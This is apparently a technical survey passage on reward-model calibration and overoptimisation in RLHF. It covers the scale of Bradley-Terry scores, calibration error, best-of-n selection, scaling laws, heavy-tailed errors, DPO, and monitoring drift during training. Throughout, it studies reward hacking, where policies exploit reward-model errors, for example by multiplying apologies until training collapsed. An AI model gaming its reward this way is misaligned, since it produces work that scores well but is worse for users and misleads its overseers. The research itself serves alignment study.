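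Sahoo then gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and took the probability of its chosen option as its confidence. ECE was 0.097 for the original model and 0.103 after training. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), although the paper's title refers to a "collapse". A control model, fine-tuned on correct answers to trivia questions, had an ECE of 0.099.

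The training reward was a very poor guide to correctness because it rewarded wrong answers. Yet the policy's confidence on other questions was almost as well calibrated as before training. The training may have been too weak to have a larger effect, since the original model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. In any case, a policy's ECE on a question benchmark does not directly measure the calibration of the reward model that trained it.

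### Why the scale of the scores matters

Suppose two responses have scores of 2 and 0, and people prefer the first 88% of the time, as the formula predicts. If the developer doubles every score, the reward model still ranks every pair the same way, but the predicted probability that people prefer the first response rises to 98%.

Doubling the scores also changes the policy that training aims at. Under the ideal KL-penalised policy, the odds between two responses are

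π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The score difference and β enter the formula only as a ratio, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. In the blue-sky example, either doubling the scores or lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the ideal share of response *a* from 75% to 93%.

If the reward model is overconfident by the same factor everywhere, a larger β corrects the error completely. A developer who tunes β by trial and error may make this correction without measuring calibration. But a single β cannot correct an error that varies between prompts. Suppose the scores have the right scale on coding questions and twice the right scale on medical ones. With β = 0.1, the policy trains on medical questions as if β were 0.05. Raising β to 0.2 fixes the medical questions but makes the penalty on coding questions twice as strong as intended.

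GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which cancels differences in reward scale between prompts. If there is no KL penalty, or it is a separate term in the loss, the overall reward scale has no effect on the policy. The division also discards correct information about scale, because a prompt whose responses barely differ in quality gets advantages as large as one whose responses differ greatly.

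### The free constant for each prompt

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, so the training data cannot determine a constant added to every score on a prompt, which can differ between prompts. On the blue-sky prompt, adding 10 to both scores would give 12.0 and 10.5 without changing the loss.

The constant is harmless in comparisons between responses to the same prompt. It cancels when GRPO or RLOO subtracts a group average, and it doesn't change which response scores highest. It also cancels in the ideal policy. In PPO with a critic, the constant doesn't change the average policy update, but it adds noise until the critic has learned to predict it.

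The constant does affect comparisons between prompts. Suppose a developer keeps only responses that score above 5 as training examples. With the constant of 10, both blue-sky responses pass, including the wrong one about the sea, while a good response to another prompt may fail with a score of 3. The same problem arises if a developer treats a raw score as absolute quality.

One remedy is to train on labels for single responses. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, did this with 186,000 chatbot responses from logs of real conversations. A language model labelled each response with one of four levels of user satisfaction, inferred mainly from the user's next message. They then trained a reward model, WildReward, to predict these labels. On 948 held-out responses to different prompts, it separated well-received responses from badly received ones much better than Bradley-Terry reward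 models did, as measured by AUC. The test somewhat favoured WildReward, because the test responses came from the same logs as its training data and were labelled the same way.

For some of its reward models, *RewardUQ* instead adds a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their average towards zero. This limits how far the constant can shift, but the score still doesn't measure absolute quality, because the penalty pulls the average towards zero whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible.

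### From calibration error to a biased policy update

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, argue that miscalibration directly distorts policy training. Their reward model reads a coding agent's complete attempt to fix a software issue and returns a probability r that the attempt succeeds. Let c be 1 if it does succeed and 0 otherwise. Let g be the gradient of log π, the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make the attempt more likely. Their derivation has four steps:

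1. Training on the score moves the policy along the average of r·g. Training on actual success would move it along the average of c·g.
2. If the reward model is calibrated, the success rate among attempts with score r is r.
3. The two averages are therefore equal, and the policy update is unbiased.
4. If the reward model is not calibrated, the bias is the average of g·(r − s(r)), where s(r) is the actual success rate among attempts with score r. ECE estimates the average size of r − s(r), so a high ECE means a large bias.

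Step 3 does not follow from step 2 alone, because it also requires that success be unrelated to g among attempts with the same score. The constant score can violate this condition. Suppose the policy has only two possible attempts, a right one with probability 0.55 and a wrong one with probability 0.45, and its single parameter is the log-odds of the right one. Then g is 0.45 for the right attempt and −0.55 for the wrong one. Training on actual success gives an average update of 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. If both attempts score 0.55, the reward model is perfectly calibrated, but the average update is 0.55 × (0.55 × 0.45 − 0.45 × 0.55) = 0, so the policy learns nothing.

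Now suppose that the right attempt scores 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2. Calibration is poor, with an ECE of 0.31, because the success rates at these scores are 100% and 0%. Yet the average update is still in the right direction, and its size, about 0.10, is 40% of the ideal. If the software also subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are exactly the same as those calculated from actual success.

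The complete bias has two parts:

average of g·(r − c) = average of g·(r − s(r)) + average of g·(s(r) − c)

The first part is the bias in step 4, which calibration removes. The second part comes from giving successful and failed attempts the same score, and calibration does not affect it. ECE also measures the first part only loosely. For example, if every score is 0.1 too high, ECE is 0.1 but the bias is zero, because g averages to zero over the policy's own attempts.

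Miscalibration can reduce the variance of the policy update, contrary to another claim by Shum and colleagues. If every score is half the true success rate, the updates are half as large as they would be with calibrated scores, and their variance is a quarter as large.

Shum and colleagues used GSPO in their own training runs, a relative of GRPO that also subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. When the learned score is the whole reward, this cancels offset and scale errors shared by all of a prompt's attempts, but errors in the spacing of the scores remain. If three attempts have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 but score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the ranking is right, but the second attempt gets a positive advantage instead of a negative one.

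### Similar selection, different training results

*SWE-RM* compares two reward models, A and B, that were almost equally good at picking one attempt from many, improving the agent's results by 4.7% and 4.5%. But when Shum and colleagues used them for reinforcement learning, the policy trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed. B's expected calibration error (ECE) was about three times as high as A's.

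However, the comparison does not isolate calibration, because A's AUC was also 0.095 higher. Picking the single best attempt mostly tests the top of the ranking, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt, so B may have failed because it ranked the other attempts badly. The reward models also trained on different data. Each used 20,000 attempts, but A's had two successes for every failure and came from several language models and sources, while B's had one success for every four failures and came from a single source.

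A later comparison has the same limitation. Shum and colleagues trained one policy with their final reward model, SWE-RM, and another with a reward model they describe as poorly calibrated. The policy trained with SWE-RM scored 20.4 on SWE-bench Live, a test of fixing software issues, and 31.3 on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The other policy scored 12.0 and 15.0. However, the second reward model was also trained on only 5,000 attempts, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM, and had a lower AUC.

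Another of their experiments, which involved no policy training, separates calibration from ranking more cleanly. They varied the ratio of successes to failures in the training data and tested the resulting reward models on attempts by the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Max:

| Successes : failures | AUC | ECE | Issues fixed, picking from 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
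| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

From the second row to the last, AUC hardly changes while ECE more than triples. Probability theory predicts this pattern. Changing the ratio of successes to failures in the training data multiplies the odds an ideal classifier assigns to each attempt by the same factor, which shifts all its probabilities but preserves their order. Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeds on 67% of issues with a single attempt, so a reward model trained on one success for every eight failures will tend to score its attempts too low.

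Training policies against these reward models would come closer to a test of calibration alone. A cleaner test would train against a single reward model twice, once with its original scores and once with scores corrected by an increasing transformation. Shum and colleagues' results show that being good at picking the best attempt is not enough for reinforcement learning, but without such a test we cannot tell how much of the difference is due to calibration.

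### Calibration measured on fixed data

Accuracy and calibration often improve together. Thies and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench2, where the model must pick the best of four responses. They converted the four scores into probabilities and found that models with lower expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rank higher on the leaderboard. The correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They leave the effect of calibration on fine-tuning to future work. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the original RewardBench. As accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.0% and 90.9% across three models, ECE fell from 26.7% to 10.6% and 5.2%.

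Peng and colleagues report a pairwise ECE of 2.76% for WildReward on the RM-Bench benchmark, against 8.81% for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. They converted the score difference d into a confidence of σ(a·d + b), fitted a and b on half of the data and measured ECE on the other half. The fitted slope a corrects the kind of scale error that is equivalent to a wrong β, so the 2.76% measures only the remaining error.

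Other figures from the same test suggest that this correction was large. WildReward was right on 87% of the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2, which were about half of all pairs. Since its overall accuracy was between 77% and 78.4%, depending on model size, it must have been right on roughly two thirds of the rest. Without rescaling, the Bradley-Terry formula would have given the higher-scored response in those pairs at most a 55% chance of being the better one. Training a policy on WildReward's raw scores would use these uncorrected differences, not the fitted probabilities. Peng and colleagues used the reward model for DPO, but not for reinforcement learning.

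Process reward models score partly written solutions. Park and colleagues interpret such a score as the probability that the language model will reach a correct answer if it continues. They estimated this probability by having the language model complete each partial solution many times and counting the correct answers. On solutions written by R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had an expected calibration error of 0.11 for MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 0.51 for the much harder AIME problems. Most of the errors were overestimates.

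Calibrating a process reward model is difficult partly because the correct score for a partial solution, like a critic's target, depends on which language model continues it. A strong model may usually finish a solution that a weak model usually gets wrong, but the process reward model's only input is the text. If the process reward model stays frozen while the policy improves, it receives new inputs, and the correct score for the same partial solution also changes.

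Park and colleagues fine-tuned the process reward model's output layer on completions of solutions to 500 training problems, so that it learned each language model's own success rates. On AIME, expected calibration error (ECE) for R1-Qwen-7B fell from 0.51 to 0.07. Temperature scaling, which rescales all predictions in the same way, worked less well because the error varied between problems. ECE was even lower for the small model Llama-3.2-1B, at 0.004, but that model solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems in a single attempt, so a predictor that always returned a number near zero would do about as well.

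Calibration helped in an experiment where the process reward model's score determined how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success takes log(0.01)/log(1 − p) attempts, which is 2 if p is 0.9 and 44 if p is 0.1. If the reward model estimates p as 0.9 when it is actually 0.1, sampling stops after 2 attempts, with only a 19% chance of success. Llama-3.2-1B solved 48% of the MATH500 problems when it always made 64 attempts. With uncalibrated scores, it stopped after about one attempt and solved 23%. With calibrated scores, it solved 46% using 64% of the full budget.

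*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested how a small reward model's accuracy and calibration change when its inputs move away from the training data. On English summaries of Reddit posts, the model's accuracy was 72.3% and its ECE 14.5%. When the summaries were translated into French, Spanish or German, accuracy fell to 65.7% on average and ECE rose to 20.0%. Translating the posts instead lowered accuracy only to 70.3%, and ECE improved to 10.8%. The reward model was thus more sensitive to changes in the responses than in the prompts, and policy training changes the responses.

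LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced random words in the summaries. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. By then the text was close to nonsense, and they note that the original preference labels might no longer apply. As with a constant score, a reward model that predicts about 50% and is right about half the time has a low ECE but gives a policy almost nothing to learn from. The overconfidence after small changes is more relevant to RLHF, although random edits are a poor stand-in for the changes a policy learns to make to raise its score.

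## Why optimisation seeks out the reward model's errors

A reward model's errors can average zero and still distort what a policy learns, because optimisation favours responses that the reward model scores too high. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, lists this amplification of errors among the field's most important open problems.

The effect appears even without training. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the software returns the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the sum of the response's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. This score ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, which is slightly more accurate than the InstructGPT reward models were at predicting labellers' choices.

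The scores have a variance of 2. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so the best of 16 responses has an expected score of 1.77 × √2, or 2.50. Its expected true quality is only 1.25. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula which, when both means are zero, reduces to

average true quality at score s = s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

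The fraction here is one half, so on average half of the winner's score is error. With 1,000 responses, the winner's expected score is 4.58 and its expected quality is 2.29. The gap between score and quality has grown from 1.25 to 2.29, but quality has risen too. Independent normal errors therefore make the score rise faster than quality without causing overoptimization.

Real errors can do more damage. Gao and colleagues gave a language model the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small reward model to pick the best response. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. The small model's top choice among 10 responses was "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the gold model scored 0.48. Its top choice among 100 was a description of a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34.

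### Heavy tails and uneven errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. If that probability is 1/t³, for example, errors above 10,000 have a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that produces them once in 1,000 responses raises its mean score by at least 10, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.02 nats, because its other responses keep the same relative frequencies. With errors above 1,000,000, produced once in 100,000 responses, the same gain requires only about 0.0003 nats. Average true quality hardly changes in either case. With the normally distributed scores above, raising the mean by 10 would require at least 25 nats.

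A KL penalty gives almost no protection against heavy-tailed errors. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero.

They then tested two open reward models on random token sequences and on text from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in mean score for 13 nats of KL divergence. This is some evidence for light tails, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the test measured scores rather than errors.

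Light tails are not enough if errors are larger for bad responses than for good ones. Suppose that half of all answers are right. The right ones have scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the wrong ones have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. A right answer outscores a wrong one 71% of the time, but the highest scores belong mostly to wrong answers:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
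|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 65% | 69% | 60% | 37% | 12% |

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for the n at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct and w for wrong answers. In the example n* is about 7. If the wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1.5, it would be about 3,000. A small difference in spread thus decides whether the problem appears almost at once or only after thousands of samples.

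Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated both kinds of problem in *Whether or Where?*. With heavy-tailed errors, the quality of the best-of-n response rose and then fell as n increased. With normal errors that were largest for bad responses, the best-of-n response could end up worse than a random one. In one of the cases where quality declined, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

They also tested 13 real reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, answers in the top eighth of scores were right less often than the average answer. All six were on a code-generation task. Picking the program that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with taking a single program. This is apparently the model whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, so light-tailed scores do not show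 that a reward model is safe to optimise.

### What calibration guarantees

If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the errors in the table above average zero among right answers and among wrong answers. Calibration is the reverse condition, that responses with a given score have an average quality equal to that score.

Suppose that, for a given prompt, the reference policy's responses with score s have an average true quality of s, whatever s is. A selection rule then multiplies the probability of each response by a factor w that depends only on the score:

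π′(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · w(r(x, y))

1. Responses with the same score get the same factor, so their frequencies relative to each other do not change.
2. The responses with score s therefore still have an average true quality of s.
3. Averaged over all scores, the new policy's true quality equals its mean score.

Best-of-n has this form, with w = n·F^(n−1) if no two scores are equal, where F is the share of the reference policy's responses with a lower score. The ideal KL-penalised policy also has this form, with w = exp(r/β)/Z. The mean score rises as n rises or β falls, so true quality rises by the same amount and overoptimisation cannot occur.

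In the first example, halving every score makes the reward model calibrated. The same response wins, but the best of 16 responses now has an expected score of 1.25, equal to its expected quality. In the example with right and wrong answers, calibration also changes which response wins. An answer with an original score of 5 gets a calibrated score of 0.12, while one with an original score of 2 gets 0.69, so best-of-n no longer picks the answers with extreme original scores.

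Under a stronger kind of calibration, each response's score is its expected true reward given all the comparison data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that the mean score then equals the mean true reward under any policy that uses only the comparisons and the prompt, even one that treats two responses with the same score differently. But the equality holds on average over the possible true rewards, so the reward model must start from correct assumptions about how likely each of them is.

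To rule out a decline under best-of-n, a weaker condition is enough. Gui and colleagues write the expected quality of the winner as

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

where Q(u) is the average true quality of the responses at quantile u of the scores. They prove that V can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere. The top of the curve matters most, because at n = 64 about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A fault confined to that 1% barely affects ranking accuracy or expected calibration error. A fault in the top 0.1% has little effect on best-of-n either until n approaches 1,000, so a test with 100 responses per prompt cannot rule it out.

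The calibration argument shows that a learned reward does not have to cause overoptimization. But real runs violate the argument's premises in at least three ways. Lambert may therefore be right in practice when he writes, in the *Over Optimization* section of his online book on RLHF, that overoptimization is unavoidable with a learned reward model.

### Where real runs break the premises

The reward model needs to be calibrated at high scores, where it has little data. Suppose the reference policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy takes 63% of its responses from the top tenth of scores, although its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 1.3 nats. Comparisons between high-scoring responses are rare. Among 100,000 random pairs, about 10 would have both responses in the top 1% for their prompt.

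*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how the reward model's errors on high- and low-quality responses affect the ideal policy. If the reward model ranks only the best 10% of responses correctly and misgrades the rest, the policy still comes close to the best possible win rate at moderate KL divergence. If it misranks the best responses, the win rate can look acceptable at first and collapse later. The calculation assumes that responses of equal quality always get equal scores, so it leaves out random error.

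Their experiments support this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with scores from written rubrics, which GPT-4.1 refined by comparing strong responses. On health questions, the trained model beat a stronger version of itself 22.4% of the time when GPT-4.1 had compared one pair of good responses per prompt, 26.5% with one pair of excellent responses, and 34.4% with four diverse pairs of excellent responses. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, which may have favoured its own rubrics. The 34.4% figure reflects more comparisons as well as better ones.

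Developers also usually check calibration on many prompts pooled together, whereas the argument requires calibration on each prompt. Suppose there are two prompts, one easy and one hard, and every response scores either 0.8 or 0.2. On the easy prompt, 90% of responses score 0.8, and 85% of those are right. On the hard prompt, 10% score 0.8, and only 35% of those are right. Across both prompts, 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80% of the responses that score 0.8 are right, so that score looks perfectly calibrated. With enough samples, best-of-n returns a response that scores 0.8 on each prompt. The hard prompt then supplies half of the responses that score 0.8 instead of a tenth, and only 60% of the returned responses are right.

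*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar problem for the ideal KL-penalised policy, where a spurious part of the reward shifts the policy by an amount that generally depends on the prompt. Gui and colleagues avoid the problem for best-of-n by grouping responses by their rank within each prompt instead of by raw score. Best-of-n gives a rank the same weight on every prompt, so prompts can be pooled without this problem. Under the KL-penalised policy, a rank's weight can vary between prompts because it depends on the differences between scores.

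Gradient updates do not affect all responses with the same score equally. An update that makes one response more likely also makes others with similar features more likely, because the same parameters produce them all. Suppose 90% of the responses with a score of 2 have a true quality of 2.1, while the other 10% contain a needless apology and have a true quality of 1.1. Their average quality is 2.0, so the score is calibrated. If training makes apologies more common across all responses, until half of those with this score contain one, their average quality falls to 1.6 while the score stays at 2.

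*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses with apologies, and the policy produced more and more apologies until training collapsed. Because apologies raised the score, even the ideal policy would have favoured them. Shared features can add to the damage by spreading a habit rewarded on some prompts to others.

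### The scaling laws of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before quality fell. Human labels for so many tests would have been too expensive, so they used their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses from the starting policy. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

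With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting gold reward set to 0, they found that these formulas fit the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

This β is a fitted coefficient, not the strength of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues fitted the formulas to data rather than deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

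As an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.3. The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1 = 2.33. The peak is therefore near d = 10.3, or about 106 nats:

| KL divergence (nats) | 25 | 106 | 225 | 786 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 2.59 | 3.09 | 2.81 | 0 |

The peak's position is very sensitive to the coefficients. With β = 0.25, it would be at about 403 nats. For best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.3 would put the peak at 2.8 nats, but a given reward model has different coefficients for the two methods.

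In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning had to move the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did, as measured by KL divergence, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. The relationship between gold reward and proxy reward was much more similar across the two methods. KL divergence is therefore useful for tracking progress within one method but poor for comparing methods, partly because a policy can change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either reward.

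Larger proxies could be optimised further. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant as the proxy grew, while β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold reward than one pass over the same data, but one pass over 8,000 did.

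Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started at a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

Their formula for independent normal errors cannot explain the decline, because in that formula the gold reward always rises with the proxy reward. They attribute most of the decline to distribution shift. Kwa and colleagues tested the tails of open reward models and reached a compatible conclusion. The decline should not occur if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, so they suspect that the errors depend on quality. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

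The gold model is also imperfect. On the riddle, the best of 30,000 responses was a sentence about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge answer. The experiments measure how a small reward model departs from a larger one of the same family, so they don't capture errors that the two share, or differences between the labels and what people want.

### Methods without a separate reward model

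DPO and related methods train the policy directly on comparisons, so there is no frozen reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless reports similar curves. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, most of the largest models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

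The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the 2022 formula. The new data therefore confirm a rise and fall but do not show that the logarithmic form fits better.

The explanation must differ somewhat from Gao and colleagues', because DPO uses the policy's own log probability ratio as the reward. A limited set of comparisons doesn't fully determine that reward. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one comparison in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. The DPO loss is lowest when the first two responses have the same probability ratio to the reference policy, however much probability goes to the third, which no labeller has seen. In a small simulation, all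 three methods moved substantial probability to responses outside the data.

Model size mattered more here than in the 2022 experiments. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. This fits Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that larger reward models were more robust, because in DPO the policy is also the reward model. The smaller models' implicit rewards also correlated more strongly with response length. Among models of the same size, accuracy at predicting preferences did not predict the win rate.

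### Separating preference data from divergence

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and labellers make M comparisons. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K can then improve the true reward by at most

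σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Divergence and data each limit how far the policy can raise the mean reward. Because rewards are normally distributed, K nats of divergence can raise the mean by at most σ√(2K), even if the true rewards are known exactly. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is only average. The policy therefore cannot do better than picking the best of about 2pM responses.

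If p is 0.01 and M is 100,000, log(1 + 2pM) is 7.6, so divergence beyond 7.6 nats cannot raise the limit of 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.5σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the divergence budget in line with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

However, their model does not produce overoptimization. Its reward model gives each response its expected true reward, which is the strong form of calibration described earlier, so the true reward levels off with a larger budget but does not fall. The model explains why gains stop, but not the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, which requires a reward model that is not calibrated in this way.

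Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M from 600 to 300,000, and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in that reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the labels were noisy, log M explained slightly more than √log M, but with larger proxies √log M predicted significantly better. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range of M, so the evidence that returns to data diminish steeply is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

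Aouad and colleagues reweighted samples from the reference policy by exp(r/β) instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning, so selection depended only on the score. Their experiments stopped at a divergence of about 8 nats. The results therefore do not cover how updates spread through shared features or the much larger divergences that reinforcement learning can reach.

### What early stopping and KL limits can do

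Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty affected the gold reward only by making the policy settle at a lower divergence on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

If the curve has this shape, a developer who does not know where the peak is loses little by stopping early. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.3, a run that stops at 25 nats gets 84% of the highest possible gain with less than a quarter of the divergence at the peak. But the proxy reward keeps rising past the peak, so the developer needs another measure of quality to find it. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each. When they trained a policy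 with one reward model, its scores from the other stopped improving after about 150,000 training samples. This check needs no new labels, but it misses errors that both reward models share.

A divergence limit that suits one method can be very wrong for another. Best-of-n with 60,000 samples is about 10 nats from the starting policy, a distance at which a PPO run may still be improving. A limit on average divergence also allows large changes on a few prompts. A policy that moves 100 nats on 1% of prompts and stays the same on the rest has an average divergence of 1 nat.

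The gain that Ackermann and colleagues got from moving the reference policy suggests that limiting divergence from that policy restricts good changes along with bad ones. Where the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, even a strict limit is not enough. Kwa and colleagues expect that a policy held to a fixed divergence would then gain almost no true quality, because making rare errors more extreme raises the score with less divergence than improving the other responses does. A bounded reward removes this particular danger.

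For best-of-n, the equivalent of early stopping is a cap on n. Gui and colleagues chose caps using half of the labelled prompts for each task and tested them on the other half. In the six combinations where the highest scores were unreliable, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with always taking the best of 32. The average gain over all 65 combinations was 0.85 points. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help about as well as their measure of how reliable the highest scores were. A developer with labelled answers may therefore not need a special test to find the reward models most at risk.

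## How drift is measured during a run

A developer who wants to stop a run before quality falls needs a way to check the training score. The available checks differ in cost and in the errors they reveal, but all work best on a fixed set of prompts that the current policy answers at regular checkpoints. If the prompts changed between checkpoints, a harder batch could look like a decline in the policy or the reward model.

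### Fresh human labels

The most direct check is to have people compare the current policy's responses with those of earlier checkpoints. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers compare responses from snapshots of a policy and used their choices to calculate an Elo rating for each snapshot. An Elo lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of being preferred, while a lead of d in the reward model's Bradley-Terry score means odds of e^d. If the reward model is right, raising the score by 1 should add about 174 Elo points. The ratings rose considerably during training but did not match the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift.

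A developer needs about 1,400 labelled comparisons at each of two checkpoints to detect a fall in a policy's win rate from 70% to 65% with 80% reliability. Labelling takes time, so the policy may have changed again before the results arrive.

A reward model can become less accurate at ranking new responses and still be calibrated. Bai and colleagues' final reward model ranked 74% of held-out pairs correctly when the responses came from early models, 70% when they came from best-of-n sampling and 67% when they came from later RLHF policies. Good responses are harder to tell apart and often have similar scores, for which the Bradley-Terry formula gives an expected accuracy near 50%. Comparing the observed accuracy with the accuracy implied by the score differences shows whether the model is calibrated on average. With an observed accuracy of 67% on the later policies' responses, the model is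 still calibrated on average if the scores imply 67%, but overconfident if they imply 80%.

Human labels also miss errors that people do not notice. In one of Bai and colleagues' test cases, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits that it does not know, and in the other it gives a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes. The reward models strongly preferred the fluent reply, and a labeller who did not check the facts might do the same. This problem could grow during a run because RLHF can make incorrect responses more convincing, according to earlier work cited in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

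### A gold reward model or a language-model judge

A larger model can replace the labellers, as the gold reward model did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It can score thousands of responses at every checkpoint, so it can show roughly when quality starts to fall, but not errors that it shares with the reward model being tested.

Fu and colleagues used language models as judges to compare ordinary PPO with their method, Preference as Reward (PAR). PAR replaces the raw score r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of the starting model's response to the same prompt. This reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's response is better than the starting model's. It cannot exceed 1, so further increases in an already high score add little. Raising the score difference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds 0.01.

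In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained with PPO on the reward model's raw scores. GPT-5-nano judged how often the policy's responses beat the starting model's. From about step 1,600 to step 2,500, the reward model's score rose while the win rate fell. From then until about step 4,000, both collapsed. With PAR, the win rate stayed above 60%.

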